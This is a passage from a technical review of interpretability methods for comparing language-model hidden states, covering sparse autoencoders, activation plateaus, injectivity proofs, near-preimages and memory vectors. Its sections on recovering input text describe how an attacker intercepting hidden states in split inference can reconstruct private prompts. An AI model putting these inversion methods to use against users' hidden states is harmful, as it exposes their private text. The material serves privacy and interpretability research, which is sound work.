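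*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the approximation on 11 language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Picozzi changed hidden states slightly at a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth and compared the measured divergence with the prediction. Over 99 measurements, the ratio of the two had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Accuracy fell with larger steps. Picozzi also used the formula to predict how much less one kind of intervention would disturb the output than another. The measured advantage was 92% of the predicted one for the smallest of three step sizes and 76% for the largest.

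*A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) goes beyond small steps by adding up the sizes of the output changes they cause along a path between the two states. The total along a straight path is an upper limit on a related distance between the two output distributions. But the states along the path may be ones that no text would produce, and how the network responds to such states has become a research topic of its own.

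### Regions where the output barely changes

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, gradually changed a hidden state from its value on one text to its value on another. In one pair of texts, the model predicts "quiet" after "The house at the end of the street was very" and "a" after "The house at the end of the street was in". They took the hidden states at the last word after the first layer, A from the first text and B from the second, and replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. Each time, they measured how far the last layer's state had moved from its original value.

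When Janiak and colleagues gradually moved a hidden state in Qwen2-0.5B from its value for one text to its value for another, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. They conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, within which moving a state has little effect on the output until it crosses a boundary. For two similar texts, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, and they infer that both states lie in one region. This inference is weaker because they divided each curve by its final value. Every curve therefore rises from 0 to 1 however little the output changes in total, and a straight line shows only that there was no sudden jump.

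They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. The regions are large, since moving between two dissimilar texts typically crossed only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of units inside the network switched between positive and negative on the way. They saw similar behaviour in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

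In their interim report on activation plateaus (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel rotated early hidden states of GPT-2 small in random directions without changing their length. For states from real text, the KL divergence barely rose until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Random vectors with the same statistics as real states showed no such plateau. A rotation of 40 degrees lowers the cosine similarity to 0.77, so in this model, two states with that similarity can produce almost the same output.

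Heimersheim expected plateaus because a network that relies on superposition might need to suppress interference between concepts before the interference adds up. A commenter replied that plateaus would appear even without superposition in a network that behaves correctly and represents concepts as directions. Heimersheim accepted that the superposition theory wasn't needed but still thought some form of error correction was. He also conceded that the result might mean little more than that GPT-2 behaves strangely when given states it never normally has.

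A 2025 forum post, *activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, traces the plateaus to the MLP blocks. In GPT-2 Large, each layer flattened the plateaus further and sharpened the boundaries between them. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers froze the MLP blocks' outputs at their average over the whole path, but freezing the attention blocks made little difference. Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without LayerNorm. The boundaries lay where the MLP blocks' outputs were most sensitive to their inputs. The post illustrates these results with a few pairs of texts, so it is unclear how general they are.

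In the middle of a plateau, the matrix JᵀFJ in the small-change formula is close to zero in most directions, even if a slightly larger change would cross a boundary. To find out whether two particular states are interchangeable, we therefore have to replace one with the other and measure the change in output.

### Sparse autoencoders

The replacement can be an approximation of the original state instead of a state from another text. The effect distance then measures whether the approximation kept what the later layers use. Researchers have applied this test most often to sparse autoencoders.

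A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero. This gives a long list of numbers f, most of which should be zero. The decoder then adds up dictionary vectors in the amounts that f specifies:

rebuilt state = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + a constant vector

Each dictionary vector d has as many entries as the state, but there are many more dictionary vectors than entries. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise

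|h − rebuilt state|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest numbers in f. Researchers interpret a dictionary vector by reading the passages in which its number in f is highest, or by asking a language model to describe what those passages have in common.

The penalty influences which vectors the dictionary contains. Suppose it contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the state is (3, 4.2), and λ is 0.1. Using the first two vectors in amounts of 3 and 4.2 rebuilds the state exactly, with a penalty of 0.1 × (3 + 4.2) = 0.72. Using only the third vector, in an amount of 5, gives (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.5, for a total of 0.54. Training therefore favors the single mixed vector, even if the network uses the two coordinates separately.

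The standard score for the rebuilt states is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of |h − rebuilt state|²) / (average of |h − average state|²)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average state. Like cosine similarity, this score depends mainly on the directions in which states vary most. If a state has four independent entries with standard deviations of 6, 1, 1 and 1, its total variance is 39, and the first entry accounts for 36 of that. An autoencoder that reconstructs only the first entry explains 92% of the variance, but if the later layers use only the second entry, it has lost all the information they use.

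### Putting the rebuilt state back

A researcher can replace the original state with the rebuilt one while the model runs, then measure either the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the replacement or the rise in its loss. Many papers report the rise in loss as "loss recovered", which is 100% if the loss doesn't rise and 0% if the rebuilt state raises it as much as a vector of zeros would.

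Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained autoencoders of eight sizes on the states in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which have 768 entries each. Four of them scored as follows:

| Dictionary vectors | Average number in use | Mean squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
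| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

These percentages overstate how well the rebuilt states work, because replacing a state with zeros raises the loss so much. Suppose a model has a loss of 3 nats, which rises to 13 with zeros and to 3.5 with the rebuilt state. The loss recovered is 95%, but the extra half nat lowers the probability of the correct token by about 40% on a typical prediction. When Leask and colleagues used the average state as the baseline instead of zeros, the smallest dictionary's score dropped from 91.5% to 87.6%.

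*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports that in the middle layers of larger models, at a fixed sparsity, the rebuilt states explained more of the variance but preserved the models' behaviour less well. It attributes the rise in variance explained to the original states varying more.

In work published in 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced hidden states in GPT-2 small with an autoencoder's reconstructions, then with random points equally far from the originals. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. He called the autoencoder's errors pathological because, if they were random, they should change the output no more than random noise of the same size.

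The choice of noise largely explains Gurnee's result. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed his measurements but pointed out that his random points lay equally in all directions, whereas real states vary much more in some directions than in others. They instead drew two random states with the same average and covariance as real ones and moved the original state along the difference between them. On about 2 million tokens, this noise generally disturbed the output about as much as the autoencoder's errors did. The two effects were nearly equal in layer 6, but other layers varied considerably, so the choice of noise doesn't explain the whole result.

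A typical error disturbs the model about as much as a realistic change of the same length, so the errors no longer look uniquely harmful, though they aren't harmless noise either. The results also show that the length of a change is, by itself, a poor predictor of its effect.

The same paper corrected one of Heimersheim's earlier results. He had reported that moving a state towards another real state changes the output sooner than moving it towards a random one. But moving from x towards y adds a multiple of y − x, which removes part of x as well as adding part of y, and this removal accounted for much of the effect. When Lee and Heimersheim used directions that didn't subtract x, real and random directions hardly differed. An effect distance between two texts' states likewise combines the effects of removing the old content and adding the new.

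The autoencoders' errors have some structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the error vectors of autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 from the original states. A linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, which suggests that the autoencoders fail on whole groups of directions. In the middle layers, larger autoencoders left about as much linearly unpredictable error as smaller ones, so if that trend continues, increasing their size alone won't remove it. The predictable and unpredictable parts of the error both raised the model's loss in proportion to their magnitude.

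End-to-end autoencoders are trained to minimise the change in the model's output, measured by KL divergence, when the rebuilt state replaces the original. Their rebuilt states can be far from the originals and still preserve the model's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim expected the dictionary vectors of these autoencoders to affect the output more strongly than those of ordinary autoencoders, but found that they didn't.

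The plateaus provide another test of whether a state is just a sum of dictionary vectors. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial states built from such vectors. When their statistics and geometry matched those of real combinations, GPT-2 responded to them more as it does to real states, but they still had no plateaus. The list of active vectors, at least as combined here, therefore leaves out something about real states.

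### Whether a sparse dictionary makes states interpretable

The main evidence that sparse autoencoders make hidden states interpretable is that their dictionary vectors often have clear descriptions. This is good evidence about a network only if the dictionary vectors of an untrained network wouldn't have clear descriptions too.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran that control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of the ordinary models, the same models before training, and copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and variance. One set of copies kept the trained embeddings. They also fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so two occurrences of the same token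 had unrelated vectors.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described the text that activated each of 100 dictionary vectors sampled from each autoencoder. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in new examples were ones that activated the vector. In many settings, the scores for the random and trained models were similar. Among the smallest Pythia models, the random ones scored lower, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Only the control with fresh random vectors scored near chance. Variance explained also did not clearly distinguish trained models from random ones.

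The descriptions were accurate. A random transformer still gives similar states to repeated occurrences of a word, so a dictionary vector can respond to "trainers" or "papers", and a language model can easily describe that pattern. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each vector's activity spread across tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in random models most vectors kept responding to one or a few tokens. Some vectors in the trained models responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions, which the random models didn't match.

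Heap and colleagues' experiment undermines the use of a high average score as proof that an autoencoder has found something the network learned to compute. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and earlier work found clearer differences. Bricken and colleagues reported that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and another group found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

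Another control randomises the dictionary and leaves the language model unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but required each dictionary vector to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. In Gemma, these autoencoders explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. Their interpretability score was 0.88 instead of 0.90, and they did about as well at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other knowledge of Paris.

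This baseline is less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that value, so it can still learn a lot. By comparison, two random vectors with 2,304 entries, the length of Gemma's states, typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. When the researchers froze the dictionary completely, the variance explained fell to 58% and the editing score dropped from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Training the dictionary therefore helps, though a random one does better than most people would have guessed.

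Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss because the researchers knew which vectors the autoencoders should find. They made each 100-entry state by adding an average of 20 vectors from a set of 3,200 random ones, some of which they used far more often than others. All four kinds of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true vectors, mostly those used most often, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all vectors were equally common, the fourth found 99.9% of them and the others almost none. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct states well even when its dictionary is mostly wrong. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself.

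We don't know the true features of a real network, but researchers can check whether different dictionaries agree. Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find "canonical units", a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They moved dictionary vectors from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, which, unlike model stitching, requires no trained layer in between. Some vectors improved the reconstruction, so they captured information the smaller dictionary had missed. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure" and had no close counterpart among the 768 vectors of the smallest dictionary. Other vectors duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had, so they made the reconstruction worse when added and could only be swapped in for existing vectors.

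The larger dictionaries were more complete, but their vectors weren't more basic. Leask and colleagues showed this by training a second autoencoder on the dictionary vectors. It approximated each of 49,152 vectors as a sum of about four vectors from a set of 2,304 more general ones, and explained 55% of the variance. The vector for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a vector's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching vector from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

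The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. To describe three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six vectors, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can use nine, including one for "blue square", so that only one is active. This is sparser, but it treats a combination as a single unit, as in the example with (3, 4.2). Even at a fixed size, the result can depend on chance. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, when computing power is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while dictionaries trained from different random seeds are barely more alike than random ones.

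Proponents can answer that more than one description can be true. A street map and a map of countries can both be accurate, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Their experiments also covered only two fairly small models and no very large dictionaries. But accepting several descriptions means giving up the stronger hope that the dictionary would list the variables the network itself uses. "Einstein" may be one unit in one dictionary and six in another, and the reconstruction score doesn't show which is right.

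Measuring effects on the output can show which dictionary vectors matter, whether or not they are real units. Picozzi removed single active vectors from the states of Pythia-410M in 303 trials and measured the change in output as KL divergence. A vector's activation strength predicted the effect of removing it well (rank correlation 0.896), but the small-change formula predicted it almost perfectly (0.997). Researchers can therefore rank the dictionary vectors that describe a state by how much the current prediction depends on them.

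### What effect distance leaves out

The effect distance between two hidden states depends on the context. If the next word must be a present-tense verb, replacing the state for "cat" with the one for "cats" changes "sits" to "sit". If the verb must be in the past tense, it is "sat" either way, and the same replacement may barely change the output. J and F both change with the text, so no single matrix gives the right distances in every context.

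Averaging JᵀFJ over contexts helps. Picozzi averaged it over four reference texts and used the result to design changes to hidden states that would shift a model's answers in a chosen way while otherwise disturbing the model little. The changes carried over to new texts, and they disturbed the reference texts about a third to a sixth as much as changes designed with Euclidean distance. The average still depends on which texts are used.

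The result also depends on which outputs the researcher measures. KL divergence weights each token by its original probability, so it can be small even when a rare token's probability changes a lot. If one harmful token becomes ten times as likely, rising from 0.0001 to 0.001, and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the divergence is less than 0.001 nats. A researcher who cares about that token should measure its probability separately.

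Most experiments with gradual replacement measure the output only at the position of the swap, so they miss information that the model uses later. Suppose a text contains "The password is heron." and a researcher replaces the hidden state at "heron" with the one for "falcon". The next token is a full stop in both cases, so the effect distance at that position is close to zero. If a question about the password appears three paragraphs later, the model can attend to the replaced state, and its answer may change.

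Researchers can detect such effects by fixing a continuation in advance and adding up the divergences at every later position, as Picozzi did for his reference texts. This works only if the continuation includes the question about the password. A small effect distance over some continuations doesn't rule out a large one over others. The model may also have copied the password to other positions that the swap didn't change.

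The problem is clearest in the last layer, where no later position reads from the state, so it affects only the next token. If "Two plus two is" and "The number of legs on a horse is" give the same next-token probabilities, the last-layer states that produced them have an effect distance of zero, even if someone could tell from the vectors which sentence was about arithmetic and which about horses.

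## Recovering the input from a hidden state

A researcher can try to recover the input text from a hidden state to find out what the state contains beyond its effect on the output.

Many people have assumed that nobody can recover the exact input from a hidden state, because attention blends vectors from many positions, normalisation removes a vector's length, and the hidden state at the last position has only a few thousand numbers however long the prompt is. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, point out that some privacy schemes rely on this assumption. In split inference, for example, a phone runs a model's early layers and sends only the hidden states to a server, so the text never leaves the phone.

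### Why two prompts almost never share a state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, different prompts give different last-token states (the states at the final position after the last layer) in decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. The function from prompts to these states is therefore injective, meaning that it never sends two inputs to the same output.

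The proof starts with two different prompts and the squared distance g(θ) between their last-token states, where θ stands for all the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution misses with probability one. For example, w² − w is zero only when w is 0 or 1, and a randomly drawn weight is almost surely neither.

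To show that g isn't zero everywhere, we only need one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different last states. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can switch off the blocks, so that the last state is just the last token's embedding plus its position embedding. If they differ earlier, we can make one attention head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ. For each pair of prompts, the weights that give both the same last state therefore have measure zero. There are finitely many pairs up to a given length, so the combined set of such weights also has measure zero. Random starting weights therefore almost surely give every prompt up to that length a different last state.

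After any finite number of training steps, the model almost surely still gives every prompt its own state. Training could break this by pushing the weights into the thin set. For example, if the loss is w²/2, gradient descent with step size 1 sends every weight w to w − w = 0, while a step size of 0.5 halves w and keeps different starting weights different. The theorem assumes step sizes between 0 and 1, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that a step on a transformer's usual loss can collapse weights in this way only on a set of measure zero.

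The theorem requires real-analytic activation functions, such as GELU. ReLU isn't one, because a real-analytic function that is zero for every negative number must be zero everywhere. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) adds that the proof doesn't cover training that clips gradients or updates the weights in low precision, both of which are common. The theorem also assumes infinitely precise numbers, so its conclusion needs to be checked on real models.

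Exceptions are also easy to build by hand. If two tokens have the same embedding, swapping one for the other never changes the state. If two positions have the same position vector, and the other weights suppress all other information about position, prompts that differ only at those positions can produce the same state. Random starting weights produce such coincidences with probability zero.

Unlike cosine similarity, injectivity doesn't depend on the network's internal coordinates, because an invertible change of coordinates can't merge two different states. Von Strauss shows that a whole family of equivalent networks shares the property. Injectivity probably extends to the output too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that different prompts almost surely give different next-token probabilities. "Two plus two is" and "The number of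 legs on a horse is" would then give very slightly different probabilities, even if both make "four" nearly certain. These results don't cover vectors that no sequence of tokens produces, such as proto-tokens, which researchers train to make a frozen model output a chosen text.

### Testing one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt. It uses the fact that the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position.

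Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, the hidden prompt is "ab", and each state is a single number. The attacker observes the states 0.2 and 0.1. Running the model on "a", "b" and "c" gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 at the first position, so the first token is a. Running it on "aa", "ab" and "ac" gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 at the second position, so the second token is b. This takes at most six trials. The candidate states at the second position are at least 0.2 apart, so the attacker would still identify b if noise had shifted the observed state by less than 0.1.

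SIPIT needs at most as many trials as the prompt length times the vocabulary size. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary, that is about a million, whereas the number of possible 20-token prompts has 95 digits. SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first.

On GPT-2 small, SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens, including some made of random tokens, in 28 seconds on average. Trying the tokens in random order took over an hour. SIPIT also recovered every token of 50 shorter prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. It tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

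SIPIT needs the states at every position in a layer. According to the theorem, the last state alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient algorithm for recovering it from that state. An attacker who intercepts the traffic in split inference would have all the states, unlike someone with a single vector from the end of a long document.

### Different, but by how much?

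Nikolaou and colleagues tested whether different prompts produce the same hidden state. They computed the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and code in several models, and compared all five billion pairs in each model. They found no collisions, which they defined as two states less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.129 apart halfway through the model. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. They compared the resulting 343 billion pairs per model in GPT-2 small and Gemma3-1B, and again found no collisions.

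Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits produced no collisions either. Von Strauss found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models when the states themselves were rounded to 8 bits, but a small number when they were rounded to 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

These tests used mostly ordinary text, but some prompts produce nearly identical hidden states in a transformer. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 7B how many 1s were in a string of 1s, then added another 1 to the string. At around 50 digits, the last-token states for the two prompts differed by close to the smallest amount the computer could represent.

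Averaging and rounding can give two different strings the same hidden state. If an attention head averages a 0 from the question and a 1 from each digit, the result is 50/51, or 0.9804, for a string of 50 ones and 51/52, or 0.9808, for 51 ones. The 16-bit number format bf16, common in language models, rounds both to 0.98047. If every other number that depends on the count also rounds to the same value for both strings, the model must give them the same answer. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the hidden states different.

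This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two averages do differ when written out in full, but the difference can be too small for the network to use.

### Other ways to recover text

Słowikowski and Majewski use a slower search than SIPIT. At each position, they start from an arbitrary input vector and adjust it by gradient descent until it produces a state close to the observed one. They then find the nearest token embeddings and test them in order of distance.

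On ten-token prompts from web pages, with GPT-2 small, this method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly when the search was limited to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. On a shared set of 100 prompts, the two settings recovered 73% and 96%. SIPIT recovered all 100 and was at least 27 times faster, so the failures come from the search and not from missing information.

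Most failures involved very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. Their embeddings lie close together, so a small error in the adjusted vector leads to the wrong token. Names, technical terms and digits were much easier to recover, which increases the privacy risk. An attacker can also detect a failed recovery without knowing the original text, because a wrong token doesn't reproduce the observed state.

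Earlier methods trained a model to recover the input. Słowikowski and Majewski describe one such method, Vec2Text, published by Morris and colleagues in 2023, which starts from a single vector for a whole text. A trained corrector repeatedly revises a guess at the text to bring the guess's vector closer to the target vector.

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) recover prompts from a model's next-token probabilities alone. These probabilities usually determine the final hidden state up to a linear map, so the team could compress each output to about as many numbers as the state has entries. They trained a second model to reconstruct the hidden prompt from the compressed outputs for several generated tokens. For Llama 2 Chat, it exactly recovered 51% of prompts that resembled its training data, 60%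 of a set of coding prompts, and 13% of a set of conversational prompts.

A trained inverter can fill gaps with what it has learned about typical prompts, so plausible text from one is weaker evidence about the state than text from SIPIT, which checks every token by running the original model. Some scores can also make trained inverters look more accurate than they are. Nazir and colleagues left out the cosine similarity between embeddings of the true and recovered prompts, which earlier papers had used, because it tended to be very high for every method.

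### What recovery leaves open

An untrained transformer is also injective, so it preserves the prompt as completely as a trained one. The first half of the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues covers random weights, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, had already proved a similar result for the states at all positions taken together. Recovering "The keys to the cabinet" from a state therefore doesn't show that the network has a concept of plural subjects, or that a person could tell from the numbers that the subject is plural.

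To test whether a network implements some algorithm, researchers often look for a map that rearranges its hidden states into the algorithm's variables. They replace one variable with its value from another input, map the result back into a hidden state, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues show that a flexible enough map, like a powerful probe, can succeed even if the network has learned nothing. With a small invertible neural network as the map, an algorithm for the sentence about John and Mary passed this test perfectly in Pythia models with random weights, which can't complete the sentence. With linear maps, Pythia-410M came close to passing only once it was fully trained. The test is therefore informative only when the maps are restricted to simple ones.

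Injectivity also means only that different prompts have different states. A function that gave every prompt its own random number would be injective too, but prompts with nearby numbers would be unrelated. To learn what a state has in common with others, we have to look at the prompts whose states are close to it.

### Near-preimages

The preimage of a hidden state is the set of inputs that produce exactly that state. For a language model's last-token state, it almost surely contains a single prompt. A near-preimage is more useful. It contains every input x whose state f(x) lies within a chosen distance ε of the given state z:

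near-preimage of z = all x with D(f(x), z) ≤ ε

Here D measures distance. The state strongly represents the information these inputs share. Information that varies among them is either missing from the state or changes it so little that it would be hard for later layers to use.

In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) developed a way to sample near-preimages and tried it on a small transformer that counts letters. The model has two layers with one attention head each. It reads a string such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and predicts 8, because "v" occurs eight times before the bar. It was right on 99.5% of new strings. The researchers measured distance as |f(x) − z|/|z| and set the threshold ε to 0.1.

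There are too many strings to check them all, so Huang and colleagues trained a second transformer, the decoder, to generate strings from a hidden state. To get a varied set, they made the decoder's sampling more random and sometimes added noise to the state. They then ran each string through the original model and measured how far the resulting state was from z, so the near-preimage excludes any string whose state is too far away.

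The decoder could still miss part of the near-preimage, which would make the state look more specific than it is. The researchers checked for this in a different model, which adds three-digit numbers, by going through all 810,000 possible inputs. In the eight cases they examined, the decoder had a reasonable chance of producing every input in the near-preimage.

In one example, the counting model has to count the letter "g", which occurs three times. At the "g" after the bar, all the strings in the near-preimage after the first attention block have "g" as the letter to count, but some contain four of them. After the first MLP block, only strings with exactly three remain, so the MLP has made the count more distinct. For the vector that the second layer's attention head adds at the colon, the count is still three in every string, but the letter can also be "c" or "m". The head passes on the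 count and drops most of the information about which letter it belongs to.

This suggests an algorithm in which the first layer counts the letter and the second copies the count to the colon, where the model gives its answer. To test it, Huang and colleagues changed one letter before the bar and transferred attention outputs from the changed string to the original. Transferring either the first layer's output at the letter or the second layer's output at the colon was enough to change the model's answer. Transferring both had almost no further effect, as expected if the count travels along a single path.

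A harder test, with strings of different lengths, showed that the model also uses length as a rough clue to the count, since longer strings tend to have higher counts. The strings in the near-preimages at the colon were roughly as long as the original, which is consistent with this.

### Images that only the network recognises

The counting experiment considered only strings of the kind the model was trained on. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, removed that restriction for networks that classify images and sounds. They started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until its activations at one stage of the network nearly matched those of a natural image. They call the result a model metamer, after metamers in colour vision, which are physically different lights that people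 see as the same colour.

The experiments included a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than the activations of two random natural images match each other, and the network put the metamer and the original in the same class. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, such as types of animal or object. Metamers from early stages were often recognisable. Those from the latest stages often looked like noise, and people did little better than chance, although the networks still classified them correctly. This happened in all ten image models in the main experiments. People also had trouble identifying words in late-stage metamers from two speech networks.

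Changes to training or design made some metamers easier to recognise, but in every model, metamers from late stages remained much harder to recognise than natural images. Other networks also tended to fail to recognise the metamers that people couldn't. This suggests that each network ignores some differences between inputs that the task doesn't require it to ignore, and that these differences vary from network to network.

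Among all possible images, the near-preimage of a late state for a dog includes patterns in which nobody sees a dog. If we looked only at photographs, we might find nothing but dogs and conclude that the state means "dog". That reading is reasonable for explaining the network's everyday behaviour if the network never receives such patterns in ordinary use, but not for predicting what it does with unusual inputs.

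Testing only similar inputs can also hide information. When Huang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary, one attention head's output seemed to contain almost no information. They suggest that the head may detect whether a sentence has this form, which would not be visible when every sentence tested has it.

### Which states count as close

The main objection to near-preimages is that they depend on a distance, which brings back all the problems of choosing a distance. Suppose two inputs give the states (30, 1) and (30, −1), and later layers use only the second number. The relative distance between the states is about 0.07, so with a threshold of 0.1 the inputs belong to the same near-preimage, and the second number looks like a detail that the state hardly represents. If the architecture allows us to multiply that number by 10 and undo the scaling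 in the next layer, the distance rises to 0.63 and the two inputs no longer share a near-preimage.

Exact recovery doesn't depend on the choice of distance, because under any distance two states are zero apart only if they are identical. But if only identical states are grouped together, every prompt is in its own group, so the grouping doesn't show which prompts are similar.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that treating all dimensions equally may be a poor choice. They also address the worry that the threshold is arbitrary, showing that different thresholds give compatible readings. In one counting example, the reading at a small threshold included the count, two possible letters and the rough length of the string, while the reading at a larger threshold included only the count and the length. The level of detail changes gradually with the threshold, but all the readings use the same equally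 weighted distance.

They also compared two distances on GPT-2 small. With cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) and a threshold of 0.1, the near-preimages of some attention heads' outputs had a clear common element, such as a particular name. Relative Euclidean distance gave the same readings, but only at a threshold of 0.4. They suspect the higher threshold was needed because GPT-2 has more dimensions, but geometry explains most of it. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine distance of 0.1 is a relative Euclidean distance of √0.2, or about 0.45. The two measures were therefore selecting nearly the same inputs, so their agreement is little evidence of what would happen with a really different distance.

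In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) shows how much the choice of distance measure can matter. Bell added noise to hidden states of Mistral-7B and simulated an attacker who compares states to pick the right prompt from a list. With Euclidean distance, the attacker succeeded 7% of the time. An attacker who knew in which directions the noise was strongest, and gave them less weight, succeeded every time, so the noisy states still contained enough information to identify the prompt.

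The most promising reply is to measure closeness by effect distance, which can give very different neighbours. In ten language models, Bell looked for the 128 directions in which small changes to a state affect the loss most. These directions accounted for about as much of the Euclidean distance between neighbouring states as 128 random ones would. For states with 4,096 entries, that means that if we kept only these directions, the distance would shrink to about 18% of its original value. Euclidean distance therefore gives no special weight to the directions that matter most for prediction. (For the largest models, Bell estimated the directions from only 200 examples, and the estimates weren't stable.)

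A decoder can partly recover information that the model does not use, so it is also important to test how a state affects the output. In the addition model, the state at the plus sign seemed to contain the first number, because the decoder's closest matches for 982 all began with 98 or 89. But all the states at that position were within a relative distance of 0.0184 of each other, and when Huang and colleagues replaced the state with its average, the output probabilities changed by less than a millionth of a nat, so the model was not using the digits there.

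If we measured closeness by effect, all inputs to the addition model would fall into one near-preimage at the plus sign. This is the right result if we want to know what the model uses, but it would hide privacy risks. Someone who steals the states from a phone's split inference could exploit any bank account digits that can be recovered from them, even if the model was never going to use those digits.

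## Different vectors that produce the same text

Different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state, but many input vectors, often far apart, can make a frozen model write the same text. Researchers find these vectors, called proto-tokens, by choosing a text and then searching for an input vector that produces it. Proto-tokens are the strongest reason to compare vectors by what someone can reconstruct from them instead of by distance.

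### Training a vector to produce a text

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, put a trainable vector v in front of a text's token embeddings. The vector starts with random entries. The model predicts each token of the text from v and the correct tokens before it, and training minimises the loss

L(v) = −[ln p(t₁ | v) + ln p(t₂ | v, t₁) + … + ln p(t_N | v, t₁, …, t_N₋₁)]

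where t₁ to t_N are the tokens. The model's weights stay fixed, so training changes only the entries of v. It ends after 5,000 steps, or earlier if the model predicts every token correctly. The researchers can then give the model v alone and let it write the text one token at a time. Each text needs its own training run, which takes up to 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU. Kuratov and colleagues call the result a memory vector.

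A model's capacity is the length of the longest text for which it predicts more than 99% of the tokens correctly. With a single vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens from old books. It could reproduce just as many from fan fiction published after October 2024, so the result wasn't due to memorised books. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens.

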